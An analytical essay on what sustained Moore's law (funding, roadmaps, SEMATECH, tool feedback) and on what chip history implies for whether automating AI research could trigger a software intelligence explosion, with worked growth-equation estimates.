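The forecast for 2026 is fairly secure, because sales had already passed $1 trillion by August, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). In a lower forecast from August, Gartner expected sales of all chips except memory to rise by only 22 percent in 2026 and attributed 36.5 percent of the year's revenue to AI data centres, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026).

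Much of the rise in memory revenue came from higher prices. WSTS credits both AI demand and a jump in average selling prices, and analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *WSTS 上修今年全球半導體產值預測 記憶體產值大增遠超預期53個百分點* (2026) point to shortages that let Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix charge more. In the funding loop under Moore's law, by contrast, firms earned more by making transistors cheaper. High memory prices are also leading customers outside AI to buy less, and a Gartner analyst quoted in Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026) expects these prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028.

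Earlier chip progress contributed to the rise in 2026, since nobody could have afforded to train today's AI models on 1990s computers. But that feedback took decades. The sudden rise came from AI companies and their investors competing for a limited supply of chips.

### Has the boom paid for better manufacturing?

Some of the money has reached equipment makers, which do much of the research behind new nodes and have more to spend on it when their sales grow. Sales of chipmaking equipment rose from $117.1 billion in 2024 to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's association. In July 2026, SEMI forecast sales of $165.9 billion for 2026, which may prove too low because third-quarter sales were 45 percent higher than a year earlier.

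Memory makers also develop their own manufacturing processes, whereas Nvidia's chip research goes mainly into design. The shift in revenue towards memory therefore increased the revenue of companies that do manufacturing research.

However, companies that have the money may not spend it on research. On the July forecast, equipment sales rise about 1.4-fold between 2024 and 2026, while chip sales rise 2.9-fold. Most of that equipment adds capacity. If research spending was 13 percent of chip sales in 2024 and has since grown as fast as equipment sales, it will be only about 6 percent in 2026. In dollars, it would still rise by around 40 percent in two years, far faster than usual.

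A large increase in manufacturing research is therefore plausible, but these sales figures can't confirm it. Memory makers have reason to be cautious, because once new factories end the shortage, their revenue could fall as quickly as it rose. They also held back in the smaller memory boom of 2017 and 2018, when research fell as a share of the industry's sales.

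## Was the steady pace a schedule the industry set for itself?

Chip firms planned around Moore's law, especially after they began writing it into joint roadmaps in the 1990s. This helps explain why new nodes arrived at regular intervals and so many companies worked on the same problems at the same time. But chips were improving quickly before anyone treated the law as a target, and the pace slowed in the 2010s even though Intel still planned to keep it up.

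### Why firms gain from a shared date

A new node needs lithography machines, light-sensitive films, masks, etching equipment and design software, mostly from separate companies. Production can't start until all of these are ready, so a supplier that finishes early has to wait for the others. A supplier that finishes late may lose its orders to a rival.

Suppose each of five suppliers can be ready in three years for $70 million or in two years for $100 million. If a supplier expects the other four to take three years, it gains nothing by spending the extra $30 million. If it expects them to take two, it could lose a generation of sales by saving that money. Suppliers have reason to keep to either date once they all expect it, so a credible announcement could move the industry from one to the other. But if one essential part takes four years regardless of spending, the node takes four years,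 whatever date the suppliers had planned for.

A date is also hard to meet when it depends on several firms. If each of the five independently had a 90 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all five would be on time would be only 59 percent. With a shared plan, the firms can see which part is likely to be late and put more money into it.

### Expectations as a cause

Carver Mead, the engineer who helped name Moore's law, said it was about human belief rather than physics, according to The Technium. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues more cautiously that patterns of technological change persist partly because engineers and others believe they will.

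His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, experts broadly agreed on how quickly supercomputers would get faster, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him that better chips would probably make it four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

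The forecast also limited what designers attempted. A faster machine was riskier and more expensive to develop, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Designers therefore aimed for the speed everyone expected instead of the highest they could reach.

Managers who would rather not invest in new machinery often do so because they assume their competitors will, and so help to fulfil a prophecy they dislike. MacKenzie calls a lasting pattern of this kind an institution, because people keep it going by building their plans and routines around it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* similarly attributes the pace of chip progress to a combination of physical limits, consumer demand and public statements about how fast the industry should move.

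MacKenzie doesn't think belief alone makes a prediction come true. He writes that many widely held predictions fail, and that the material world helps determine which patterns can last. He also has little direct evidence about chips, and complains that hardly any research has been published on what caused Moore's law.

### When did the law become a target?

Mollick (2006) found that the law had little influence on the industry at first. Discussing the 1975 forecast, Moore told him, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it."

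The early record also looked more regular than it was. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he found few products that came close to what factories could make. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in *Science* and, in simplified form, in *Scientific American*, but labelled it as if it covered circuits in general. Mollick thinks these popular articles did much to make the law seem infallible.

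Moore's forecasts also drew on inside knowledge. The last point on his 1965 graph was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. In 1975 he expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to end progress in circuit layout by leaving almost no space to save. These memories failed because background radiation disturbed them, and the doubling time lengthened almost at once instead of over the following five years.

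Mollick writes that by the mid-1980s people closely identified the industry's pace with Moore's law. In his data, the density of DRAM memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He attributes this regular pace largely to competition from Japan, and his main evidence is the generation of chips that stored about 64,000 bits each.

American firms tried to get a head start on the next generation by including new techniques in their 64K chips, but almost all ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead, and reached the market almost two years earlier. Because the cost per memory chip falls quickly as a firm makes more, latecomers had higher costs and had to sell at prices that had already dropped. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

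Mollick argues that a few years earlier, the same delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips, since too few other firms could have made them. With more competitors using different methods, at least one was likely to be on time. Firms that tried to move too far ahead also did badly in the market, which helps explain why progress came in regular steps.

This mechanism only requires a firm to fear that a rival will launch first, so it can work even if nobody believes in Moore's law. Experts often doubted that the law would last. According to The Technium, IBM scientists gave it ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988, and Moore himself expected it to end at 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997. If belief had been the main cause of the steady pace, these doubts should have slowed progress, but there is no sign that they did.

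### Roadmaps, and firms that beat them

The Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first national roadmap in 1992. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). For each future generation of chips, it listed what lithography, materials and other technologies would have to achieve, and by when. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in production.

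Suppliers paid attention to the roadmap. The Technium quotes Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, as saying that firms could see from it what performance the industry needed and by which date. The historian David Brock credits the roadmap with turning Moore's law from a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to agree, and Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

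Yet the leading firms treated the published schedule as a minimum pace and tried to beat it. In 1996 Moore described a roadmap with a new generation every three years, but the industry was already moving to a two-year cycle. He later explained that once firms recognised the three-year pattern, they shortened it to get ahead of their competitors.

If Intel had kept its pre-1994 pace, it would have introduced about seven nodes over the next 20 years instead of ten or eleven. If each node doubled density, its chips in 2014 would have been about a twelfth as dense as they were. The roadmap can't account for all of the difference, because research spending was also growing quickly in the 1990s and Intel was catching up with memory makers.

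Hard disks are a clearer case of a company choosing the pace. IBM dominated the industry and improved the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year from 1956 to 1991, a pace that let it keep high profit margins. Competitors with smaller disks then began to improve faster. In 1990 IBM set a new target of 60 percent a year, and IBM and its competitors increased their research spending. By the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100 percent a year.

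For decades, then, IBM's schedule kept progress slower than was technically possible. Chipmakers may sometimes have held back in the same way, but the American firms' experience with 64K memory suggests that moving faster was risky for them.

### Did SEMATECH increase research or reduce duplication?

SEMATECH was a more direct attempt to coordinate research. Fourteen US chipmakers formed the consortium in 1987 and 1988, when the American industry was struggling against Japanese competition. The Defense Department paid half of its budget of about $200 million a year.

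Under SEMATECH's original plan, each member would pay 1 percent of its chip revenue, up to about $15 million a year (Flamm and Wang 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*). Chip firms were spending 10 to 12 percent of their sales on research in the early 1990s, so the fee would have been about a tenth of a typical research budget, or less for the largest members.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about SEMATECH's effect on research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that also helps other firms, so they spend more in total. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members spend less because they stop duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at US chip firms between 1971 and 1993. They found a small and only marginally statistically significant fall among SEMATECH's members,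 and concluded that sharing was the better explanation.

Flamm and Wang reply that commitment could also have reduced spending. One firm's research helps its rivals if the results leak out, but it also hurts them by letting the firm undercut their prices. Firms that set their research budgets together consider both effects. If little leaks out, they may agree to do less research than before, even if they share none of the results. We therefore can't tell from the fall in spending which hypothesis is right.

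Some other evidence suggests that SEMATECH was useful. John Horrigan's doctoral research, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on those of specialised chipmakers such as Intel. Firms outside the consortium also seemed to benefit somewhat. After government funding ended in 1996, members chose to pay more than before, so they presumably thought the research was worth the money.

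In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new plan to shorten the time between chip generations. New generations did arrive faster soon afterwards, but so much else changed in that decade that it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed.

If sharing did reduce duplication, the industry got more progress from each dollar of research. Coordination would then have held down the cost of Moore's law, whereas we usually think of a self-fulfilling prophecy as making firms spend more.

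### Did the schedule raise spending?

A shared date can affect how much firms spend as well as when. MacKenzie reports that the supercomputer maker Cray Research set its research budget at 15 percent of revenue. If all chipmakers had budgeted a fixed percentage of revenue, the roadmap could have changed what they worked on, but it could have changed the size of their budgets only by increasing sales.

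Between about 1980 and 2016, chip firms roughly doubled the share of sales they spent on research. We would expect this if they treated the date of the next node as fixed and spent whatever was needed to meet it. Competition over chip designs could also have raised the share, so the evidence is only suggestive.

If firms did set their budgets this way, the steady growth of transistor counts is less surprising. As each doubling became harder, they would have increased research enough to stay on schedule. In that case, the 18-fold rise in research effort was partly a result of the target. But progress would still have depended on rising research investment, because the firms could not have met the schedule with the research effort of 1971.

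### Why the schedule stopped working

From 2007 Intel publicised its own schedule, called "tick-tock". It moved to a smaller manufacturing process one year and introduced a new processor design the next. Engineers therefore never had to debug a new process and a completely new design together, and computer makers knew when to expect each product.

In 2016, with its 10-nanometre process running late, Intel abandoned the schedule and added a third step for improving products on the existing process. The last edition of the ITRS also came out in 2016. The engineering society IEEE replaced it with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which focuses more on what data centres, phones and other systems will need from future chips.

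The order of events suggests that technical trouble came before any loss of faith in the schedule. Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014, while the international roadmap was still running. Intel had a plan, the money to carry it out and strong reasons to meet its dates, because TSMC and Samsung overtook it when it missed them. But it could not get the new process to work well enough on time.

A public roadmap had also become less useful. With only three or four leading manufacturers left, each could arrange dates directly with its suppliers, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung had done when they invested in ASML in 2012. The end of the ITRS was probably more a result of the changes in the industry than a cause of the slowdown.

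Some shared plans, such as the move to 450-millimetre wafers, failed even while Moore's law was holding. Putting a goal in the roadmap did not guarantee funding either, as the ITRS found with its goals for computer modelling.

### What a target needs from the technology

The Technium argues that if belief were enough, other industries would have had their own Moore's laws. Investors in batteries and solar cells would also have profited from a doubling every two years, but neither technology improved nearly as fast as chips. Solar panel prices have since fallen enormously, which weakens the example on cost. But the efficiency of solar cells could never have followed Moore's law. A panel that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity can double its efficiency only twice, because a third doubling would take it past 100 percent.

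Chips had much more room to improve than motors, aircraft or solar panels, because a transistor still works as a switch when it is far smaller. The other technologies have to handle a useful amount of energy, so engineers can't get the same benefit by shrinking them.

The Technium also points out that steady exponential progress often began before anyone noticed it. Magnetic storage density was rising exponentially from 1956, decades before the trend got a name. Ray Kurzweil traced a similar improvement in the cost of computation back to 1900, through vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators. These examples show that a technology can improve exponentially without a target, but they are not a random sample, because people name laws after technologies whose progress turned out to be regular.

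They also leave open how fast a technology will improve, and the hard-disk industry shows that firms can change the rate. For chips, competition and shared target dates probably did the most to determine whether a node took two years or three. They could influence the pace only while firms had a way to make smaller, working transistors at a cost customers would cover.

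## Why did these feedbacks not make chip progress accelerate?

Better chips improved the tools and raised the budgets for chip research, but each doubling also made the next one harder. Together, the two feedbacks were at most strong enough to offset this growing difficulty, so they could keep progress steady but not speed it up.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known argument that computing should speed up comes from Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. It has three premises:

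1. Each generation of a technology provides better tools for making the next. Computers, for example, help engineers design their successors.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it.
3. When one method reaches its limits, another takes over. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and suggested three-dimensional circuits as a replacement.

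Kurzweil's first two premises are the tool and funding feedbacks. He concludes that computing's growth rate is itself growing exponentially. He measures computing speed per dollar, which he says doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

In Kurzweil's model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow by a constant percentage a year. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate rise. In the research equation, this amounts to setting β to 0 and λ to 1, so that no doubling is harder than the last and twice the spending gives twice the growth rate. Spending in the model grows at a fixed rate regardless of the technology, so the acceleration comes from outside money, even though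 the second premise describes a feedback.

The model fits transistor counts badly. If it were right, the historical rise in research effort would have cut the doubling time from two years in 1971 to about six weeks by 2014.

Kurzweil's own measure, speed per dollar, also stopped accelerating. The formula he fitted to 20th-century machines implies that it would rise about 3,300-fold between 2000 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues' data on Intel's processors imply a rise of about 180-fold, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Specialised processors may have done better on programs that suit them.

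The premise about tools is correct, but it doesn't imply that new chips arrive sooner. In a comment on AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel engineer reported that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The extra computing power went into handling the complexity.

### Adding both feedbacks to the research equation

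We can extend the research equation to include both feedbacks. This is a derivation, not a published estimate. It assumes that the exponents stay constant and that both feedbacks act immediately and depend only on the transistor count, A.

Suppose better tools multiply what each researcher achieves by A^φ. Suppose also that research effort is X × A^ψ, where A^ψ is the part that chip progress pays for through higher sales, and X is the part that grows for outside reasons, such as a larger world economy. If β₀ is the rise in difficulty before any help from tools, then

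growth rate of A = α × A^(λφ + λψ − β₀) × X^λ

If X stays fixed, growth speeds up when λφ + λψ exceeds β₀, stays constant when they are equal, and slows down otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues give a general version of this rule. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, add the products, and check whether the total exceeds 1. For chips, the total is 1 − β₀ + λφ + λψ.

The measured β of 0.2 is already net of the tool feedback, so it equals β₀ − λφ. The next table shows what this means for three invented strengths of the tool feedback, with λ = 1:

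| Gain from tools per doubling of A | φ | β₀ | Total gain from tools, 1971–2014 | Total rise in difficulty, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | None | 18-fold |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.34 | 8-fold | 140-fold |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 130-fold | 2,300-fold |

Measured research productivity falls 18-fold in every row, so we can't use the transistor record to determine which row is right. But the record does show that tools alone did not sustain the pace, however much they helped.

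### Why steady growth doesn't reveal who paid

β already includes the tool feedback, so chips could have kept their pace without outside growth only if λψ equalled β. If chip progress caused all the growth in research effort, ψ was 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19. With λ = 1, β has the same value, so the condition would be met.

This match is not evidence that chips paid for their own research. Both numbers are the growth of effort divided by the growth of the transistor count, so they would match for any technology that grew steadily. Chip sales could have caused all of the rise in effort, half of it or none, and the curve would look the same:

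| ψ | Yearly growth in outside effort needed to keep A growing at 35% | Doubling time if outside effort then stops growing, after ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | Nearly 8 years |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | Nearly 4 years |
| 0.19 | None | 2 years |

We can tell these cases apart by where the money came from. On the measure that divides by GDP per person, each doubling of the transistor count needed about 12 percent more research effort, while chips' share of world output rose by about 8 percent. That gives a β of 0.16 and a ψ of about 0.11, so the funding feedback was about two-thirds as strong as it needed to be.

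If outside effort had stopped growing in 1971, these values imply there would have been about 16 doublings by 2014, or 11 without any funding feedback. The actual number was nearly 22. The estimate of 16 is no more reliable than the 8 percent figure used to calculate it.

It may seem suspicious that the feedback was so close to the strength needed for steady growth. If ψ had been 0.05 too high, with no outside growth, the growth rate would have quadrupled by 2014. Perhaps ψ was not a fixed property of the market. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have increased its resources just enough to achieve a certain percentage improvement. This fits the evidence that chip firms planned around a schedule. A firm with such a target would spend extra money on other things instead of making chips improve faster.

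### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a much stronger feedback. Suppose human researchers, who always think at the same speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were instead programs running on those computers, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second would take nine months, the third four and a half, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky thinks progress should become much faster once researchers can speed up their own thinking, but he doesn't offer this calculation as a forecast.

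His numbers assume that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. We can drop that assumption by using the β of 0.2 measured for chips. If research effort is proportional to A, then ψ is 1, more than five times its highest plausible value in the historical record. With λ = 1,

growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 0.2)

Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.8), or 0.57, of the time of the one before. If the first takes two years and researchers move to the faster chips after each doubling, the total time is

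2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + 0.38 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.57) = 4.7 years

With β = 0, the total would be four years, so the diminishing returns measured for chips would delay the explosion by only eight or nine months.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep to its old curve after machines became far more powerful than human brains. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the law going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the researchers' ability. In the equation, that would require β to rise from 0.2 to 1 just as machines took over the research. Yudkowsky calls such a coincidence unreasonable.

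A β of 1 throughout the history of chips doesn't fit either. Research effort would have had to double with each doubling of the transistor count, reaching 3.4 million times its 1971 level by 2014. Yudkowsky credits the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out that Intel would then employ 343 million people, far more than it does.

The weaker part of the calculation is how far it extrapolates. After just over four doublings, research effort in the thought experiment would have grown by a larger factor than it did over the whole historical period. We have no evidence from chips about what much larger increases would do. If doubling effort gave much less than double the growth, the explosion would come later. With λ = 1/2 and r still at 5, the doublings would take about eight years in total.

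### Hanson's and Felten's objections

In an online debate with Yudkowsky about self-improving AI in late 2008, the economist Hanson objected that a loop in which each factor encourages the next doesn't have to accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out what even the simplest growth models include. The history of chips supports the first point, since there were two real feedbacks but progress didn't accelerate for long. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, though, because the feedback there is several times stronger.

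Hanson also distrusts forecasts that rely on quantities nobody has measured, such as the underlying difficulty of improving chips. Such quantities are easy to invent, he argues, so we should first check that they are useful in cases we know well. Yudkowsky replies that a trend measured with human researchers may not hold for other kinds of researchers, because the time a doubling takes depends on the engineers. Minds that think a million times faster than people would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he says it would be strange if they still needed 18 months for the next generation of chips.

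Yudkowsky is right that the old trend is a poor guide to such a different situation. But Hanson's caution also applies to the research equation, which failed to predict Intel's steady pace during the research plateau of the 2000s.

The computer scientist Ed Felten argues in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. He gives Moore's law as an example of ordinary exponential growth at an unusually high rate. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the world population's annual growth rate once rose from 0.001 percent to 1 percent. Growth can therefore accelerate for a long time, even if not forever.

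Felten's second post on the Princeton CITP blog has a stronger argument, based on computer chess. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but chess ratings rose only linearly. If designing better machines is like chess, a machine that is many times more powerful will be only slightly better at designing its successor, and no explosion will follow.

This depends on the unit of measurement. By Felten's definition, a player with a 100-point advantage should win 64 percent of the time, so each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. The rating and the odds are two measures of the same results, and it isn't obvious which is the better analogy for research.

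Still, Felten's objection would be decisive if research output rose that slowly. Suppose each doubling of chip speed adds only as much research effort as the original team supplied, so effort goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. With β = 0.2, progress speeds up to about three times its original rate after six doublings, then slows, returning to its original rate after 23. Whether the feedback causes an explosion therefore depends on how much more research a faster chip can do. Moore's law gives little evidence on this, because people did most of the research.

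### Physical limits

Physical limits rule out infinitely fast progress, but they allow a period of acceleration. On the most advanced chips, neighbouring gates are almost 50 nanometres apart, and the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres. Even if engineers could fit a transistor into each repeat, the number of transistors on a flat chip could double only about 13 more times. But the researchers in the thought experiment would finish all 13 doublings within the same 4.7 years.

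Critics also point to problems that grow well before chips reach any absolute limit. *Summary*, a forum post about a philosophy paper against the singularity hypothesis, says Moore's law is getting harder to maintain because adding transistors is expensive, physically difficult and energy-intensive. The measured β already includes the effect of these problems up to 2014, so they are a further objection only if β rises as chips approach their limits. The slowdown since 2014 makes that plausible.

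### Experiments and equipment

The most serious objection is that chip research involves much more than thinking. In the debate over *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of the tool feedback at Intel by asking how much the company's progress would change if it had far more or far less computing power. He expected that computers from ten years earlier would slow Intel down very little.

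The former Intel engineer disagreed, at least about design. The engineer estimated that with computing power from ten years in the future, Intel could complete design cycles hundreds of times faster. But developing a manufacturing process also requires physical experiments, and many of these would take as long as before. The engineer therefore assumed, very conservatively, that process development would not speed up at all. Under that assumption, Intel would have made more radical designs with the same number of transistors, because the process limits how many fit on a chip. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

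Adding experiments changes the result of the thought experiment. Suppose researchers spend half of the first two-year doubling thinking, which speeds up as before, and the other half waiting for wafers and equipment. The table shows how many years each doubling takes. In the last column, the waiting time grows by 15 percent per doubling, as research effort did historically.

| Doubling | Thinking only | With a fixed year of experiments | With experiments that also get harder |
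|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1.06 | 2.06 |

If each doubling needs a fixed year of experiments, progress approaches one doubling a year but never exceeds that rate. If each doubling needs more experiments than the last, the third doubling is the quickest, and the sixth takes longer than the first. The one-half share for experiments is made up, but a smaller share would only postpone the slowdown.

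Yudkowsky replies that faster researchers could learn more from each experiment, and would put their money into faster equipment once equipment was holding them back. He also notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time usually limits progress more than equipment does. Telescopes and particle accelerators are exceptions, because astronomers and physicists schedule every minute of their use. Chip fabs also run day and night, so by this test chip manufacturing is closer to astronomy than to most research.

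Money can buy more equipment, but new kinds take time to develop. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took 18 years to go from a research machine to mass production. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that every feedback loop that might drive an intelligence explosion has built-in delays, including the one that runs through chip factories.

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would rather improve its own software or spread to more existing computers than wait years for a new generation of chips.

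## What does chip history imply for automated AI research?

Chip history shows that feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, but it doesn't rule out acceleration in AI. If AI systems took over all of the research, each improvement would add far more research effort than a better chip ever did. But AI research seems to get harder more quickly than chip research did, and current estimates leave it unclear which effect would be larger.

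### When the researchers are the product

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a policy paper by more than 20 researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic. It considers a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays about the same.

They use the same research equation that economists use for chips, with A now measuring the quality of the software. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a new version needs half as much computing to do the same work. A company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Research effort doubles whenever A doubles, so the equation becomes

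growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips powering better chip-design tools. They think AI may differ because it could do more of the research that improves it. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the research. Chip-design software sped up only part of chip research, since wafers still took months to process.

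### How high is r for AI software?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. They measured research effort by the number of different people who had published in a field, and progress by training efficiency, or how much less computing it takes to train a system to a given level of performance.

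Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares two of these values with other published ones, including an estimate for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025):

| Field and source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
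| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for their third field, 0.38 to 2.71, is the widest of the three.

Counting authors is a rough way to measure effort, as is using patents to divide up chip companies' research budgets. If people in neighbouring fields contributed to the progress, and their numbers grew faster or slower than the number of authors, the estimate of r is too high or too low.

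The central values are still useful for comparison with chips. To keep growth constant, effort must rise by 78 percent per doubling of A if r is 1.2, and by 44 percent if r is 1.9. The chip figures below use research spending and sales divided by GDP per person.

| | Extra effort needed per doubling | Extra effort the doubling itself provides |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 12% | About 8% |
| AI software, with AI doing all the research | 44–78% | 100%, by assumption |

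Each doubling in chips needed little extra research effort, but feedback supplied slightly less than that. AI software needs much more extra effort per doubling, though full automation would supply more than enough. This result depends heavily on the 100 percent figure in the table's last cell.

### Why an r of 5 for chips is not comparable

The r of about 5 for chips counts all research spending, including machines and materials, so it doesn't show that chips were several times closer to an explosion than AI software is. For a software explosion, Chan and colleagues consider what happens when only research labour grows, and they point out that this makes r lower. If wages made up half of chip research budgets and each input contributed in proportion to its cost, doubling the number of engineers without buying more equipment would give an r of about 2.5.

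The units also differ, and the choice of unit affects the test. An r of 1 is the dividing line only if doubling A doubles research labour. This holds when A measures how efficiently AI systems run, because halving the computing each system needs doubles the number a company can run. Transistor counts had no such link to the number of chip engineers.

Existing estimates for AI don't quite use the right unit either, since they measure training efficiency. More efficient training gives a company a more capable system for the same money, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could be too cautious, because a brilliant researcher may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

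The estimates may also be too high. Companies were using more and more computing for training in the years that the data cover, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly at large scale. Some of the progress counted as the work of researchers may therefore have come from more hardware, which wouldn't be growing much in a software explosion. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and including these could raise r.

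### A tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. Nine doublings take

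4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … = about 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

This holds only if AI systems do all the research, r stays at its estimated level and nothing else holds the work back. It also requires nine doublings, which would make the software about 500 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

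The estimated time is also sensitive to λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume that some researchers duplicate each other's work. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. We learned little about λ from the chip record, so even if we knew that r was above 1, it would be hard to say how quickly an AI explosion would unfold.

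In one respect, the calculation may underestimate the pace of progress. It starts from today's pace, but full automation could first bring a sudden increase in research effort. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) each day. In one set of AI research tasks, systems used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing than today's systems do.

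Taken literally, the equation implies that such a jump in effort would cause an absurdly large jump in the growth rate. But economists have tested it mostly on technologies that grew by a few percent a year while research effort rose gradually. Even the chip data, which cover unusually fast growth, include no increase in researchers close to a thousandfold within a few years.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

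Full automation is still hypothetical, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing from outside. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Doubling the computing used for training has historically raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

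They also estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. For that to happen, the 4.5 points have to double researchers' productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

The actual gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Staff surveyed by Anthropic in 2026 said AI made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model had little effect on productivity, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

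Both numbers could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the fourfold gain is an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. The threshold may also be too high. One recent estimate is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. So whether 9 percent is enough depends on which published estimate of efficiency one uses.

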